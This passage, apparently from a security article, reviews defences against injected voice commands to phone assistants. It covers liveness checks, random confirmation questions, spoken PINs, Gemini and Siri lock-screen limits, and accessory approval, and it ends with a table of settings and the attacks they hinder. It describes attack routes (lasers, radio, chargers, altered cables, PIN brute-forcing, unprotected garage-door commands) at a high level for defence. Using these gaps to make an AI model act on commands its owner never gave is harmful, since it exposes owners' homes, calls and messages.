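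Another way to check for a live speaker is to measure something besides the sound. Abdullah and colleagues describe VAuth, which compares the microphone's signal with vibrations on the surface of the user's body. It should catch injected speech, however well it imitates the owner's voice, because a false command does not make the owner's body vibrate. The drawback is that the owner has to wear a device. VoiceLive checks a phone's stereo recording for features of a human vocal system, and VoiceGesture checks for the movements of a mouth saying a passphrase.

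Abdullah and colleagues rate these methods as applicable to any kind of attack, unlike a shield or a light barrier. They give the methods their second-best mark for detection and their worst for processing speed and for removing a false signal. The researchers have a competing hardware design, so their marks may be biased, but the low mark for removing a false signal is hard to dispute, because software that recognises a false command can discard it but can't recover what the owner was saying at the same time.

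Sugawara and colleagues propose comparing the signals from a device's several microphones, because sound spreads to all of them while a narrow laser beam reaches only one. Their attack worked with the beam on a single microphone, so the products they tested evidently did not require the signals to match. This comparison would be less decisive against electrical interference, which can enter several microphone circuits at once. Timing might still distinguish interference from speech. Speech that travels along the line between two microphones 10 centimetres apart reaches the second about 0.3 milliseconds after the first, whereas an electrical disturbance reaches both almost together. A detector would have to allow for a voice from midway between the microphones, which also reaches both together.

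### Asking before acting

A confirmation step makes the assistant wait for a second command before it acts. Siri asks before it sends a message unless the owner has turned on Automatically Send Messages. Since the right answer is always some form of "yes", an attacker can prepare it in advance. In the 2024 experiment with smart glasses, Siri accepted a "yes" from a loudspeaker before opening the trunk of a Tesla.

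Lopes Esteves and Kasmi recommend that the assistant ask a question whose answer changes every time, such as an audio captcha (a spoken puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines). If the assistant reads out a random three-digit number and asks the user to repeat it, an attacker who can't hear the number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it. This would hinder most of the published attacks by radio, mains and wireless charger, since they send commands without receiving the replies. Sugawara and colleagues propose a similar defence against lasers fired through a closed window.

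An attacker using the altered cable can still answer a random question, because the cable carries the assistant's voice to them. Anyone with a microphone hidden in the room can do the same. A correct answer therefore shows that somebody heard the question, which a fixed "yes" does not, but it doesn't show that the owner heard it.

Having to answer a question before an assistant carries out a command is tiresome, especially for a simple request such as setting a timer. Sugawara and colleagues warn that extra steps discourage people from using a product. Assistants could ask such questions only before sensitive actions, but someone would have to decide which actions are sensitive.

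Spoken PINs can be a weak defence. In 2020, some smart-home products required one before a smart speaker could unlock a door. Amazon's Alexa allowed three wrong attempts and then required the owner to use the phone app. Google Assistant left the check to lock makers. Sugawara and colleagues found that one popular smart lock set no limit on attempts, so a computer-generated voice could try every four-digit code in about 36 hours. Spoken PINs are also easy to overhear, and people tend to reuse them.

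The PIN protected a particular command, but another command could have much the same effect without requiring it. For example, "open the garage door" often worked without the code needed for "unlock the front door". The Tesla experiment used preset Shortcuts phrases to exploit a similar gap.

### What a locked phone will do

The most reliable identity checks on a phone do not involve sound, because interference in a microphone circuit cannot supply a fingerprint, a face or a typed passcode. If the phone is locked, an injected command therefore cannot carry out any action that requires unlocking it.

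Most Android experiments used Google Assistant, which Google is now replacing with Gemini on phones. Simons (2026), in *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, reports that the change began on 4 September. Gemini has its own permissions, so results from Assistant do not automatically apply to it.

According to Google's *How your Gemini mobile app can help when your phone is locked*, Gemini on a locked phone can answer general questions, set alarms and timers, create reminders, give directions, control music, turn on the flashlight, change the volume and operate most smart-home devices. The owner must unlock the phone first for requests that involve personal content, such as reading the owner's calendar. One switch turns off answers to general questions on a locked phone, and another controls calls and text messages.

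Calls and messages are the most important actions to limit, because an attacker can use them to listen to a room, run up charges or impersonate the owner. According to Android Authority, both were off by default when Google introduced them on the lock screen. Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* explains that the owner has to turn on both of Gemini's lock-screen switches and the phone's own setting for sensitive notifications before Gemini can read and answer notifications there.

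In earlier experiments, Giechaskiel and colleagues made a phone turn on its flashlight and call a contact. On a locked phone with Gemini's original settings, these rules would block the call but still allow the flashlight command. A stranger turning on a flashlight is a nuisance at most. Smart-home commands are more worrying because their effect depends on what the owner has connected.

Google Assistant's limits were slightly different. It required the phone to be unlocked before it would open other apps, and it normally gave personal results on a locked phone only to a matching voice. An optional setting gave those results to anyone who started Assistant without saying "Hey Google", for example by tapping the screen. This helped people who could not or did not want to say the phrase, but it also removed the voice check when Assistant was started without it, which is what a false button press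 imitates. Google's description of the setting, however, mentions only gestures on the screen.

On an iPhone, the main control is a switch called Allow Siri When Locked, which O2's *How to select Siri settings on your Apple iPhone 16* describes for iOS 26. Even with the switch on, Siri refuses some requests while the phone is locked. In *Siri fails to control Schlage Encode Plus when iPhone locked* (2026), a post on Apple's support forum, an owner complains that Siri won't operate a smart door lock until they unlock the phone. In another post, *Siri will not read messages while phone is locked* (2026), a user makes the same complaint about messages and adds that their older Apple devices still read them aloud. These are two people's experiences, not a statement of Apple's rules, but the restrictions they find inconvenient would also stop an attacker from opening a front door or hearing a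 private message.

Apple lets people set Siri to answer only on the screen, which is useful in a meeting but makes an injected command easier to miss. A spoken reply is often the only audible sign of such a command, so an owner who has silenced it would have to be looking at the phone to notice.

### Accessories that need permission

Phones now also restrict which accessories can connect to them. By default, an iPhone connects automatically to an accessory that the owner plugs in while the phone is unlocked. iPhones with a USB-C port, but not those with the older Lightning port, offer two stricter settings. One requires the owner to approve each new accessory, and the other requires approval every time an accessory is plugged in.

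According to Apple's security guide, an iPhone that has been locked for more than an hour also refuses all new data connections until the owner unlocks it. During the first hour, it accepts connections only from accessories it already recognises, and it stops recognising an accessory 30 days after its last use. If no accessory has made a data connection for more than three days, the phone refuses new connections as soon as it locks. The one-hour period spares people from entering a passcode each time they reconnect to a car or computer. Apple says this period is necessary because accessories have no cryptographically reliable way to identify themselves before they connect.

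Apple says these rules are meant to limit threats such as malicious chargers, but it does not mention false headsets, so it is unclear whether the rules would stop an altered cable.

A prompt helps only if people understand it. The iOS 26 prompt is for permission to let an accessory connect, and 9to5Mac points out that an owner could mistake this for permission to charge. The phone charges either way, so an owner using an ordinary charger loses nothing by refusing. Wang and colleagues recommend that phones simply show a notice when they detect a headset, as some Android phones already did. This could alert an owner who knows they plugged in only a charger. However, the notice does not block anything, and the owner will not see it if the phone is in a bag.

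These defences do not affect interference that arrives through a non-malicious charger, a charging pad or the air, because the interference involves no connection request.

### Which settings hinder which attacks

Lopes Esteves and Kasmi wanted finer controls that would let owners decide which apps and actions voice commands can trigger and which need authentication. Phones now have several such controls, and they block different attacks.

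| Setting | Published attacks it would hinder | What it leaves open | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake word off | Radio, mains and wireless-charger attacks that begin with a spoken wake word | False button presses and touches | Hands-free use |
| Headset activation off | Altered cable and the 2015 radio attack, where they imitate the button | Attacks that use the wake word | Starting the assistant from a headset |
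| Assistant off while locked | All attacks on a locked phone's assistant, including the Tesla commands through smart glasses | Attacks on an unlocked phone | Voice help without unlocking |
| Calls and messages only after unlocking | Calls such as those injected through charging pads | Music, lights and other permitted actions | Calling while driving or cooking |
| Approval for each new accessory | Altered cable, if the phone treats it as an accessory | Radio, mains and wireless chargers | A moment at each new connection |

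Lopes Esteves and Kasmi also asked for safe defaults and a warning to anyone who loosens them, because a setting protects only the people who find it. Google met the first request for lock-screen calls by leaving them off by default. But Android Authority reported that Gemini's links to services such as Maps and Flights were on by default for people who had already used an assistant on the lock screen.

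The US Defense Department's security guide for iOS 26, reproduced by Stigaview, requires administrators to confirm that Siri is disabled on the lock screen, rather than leaving the choice to the owner. They must check both their management software and the phone itself.
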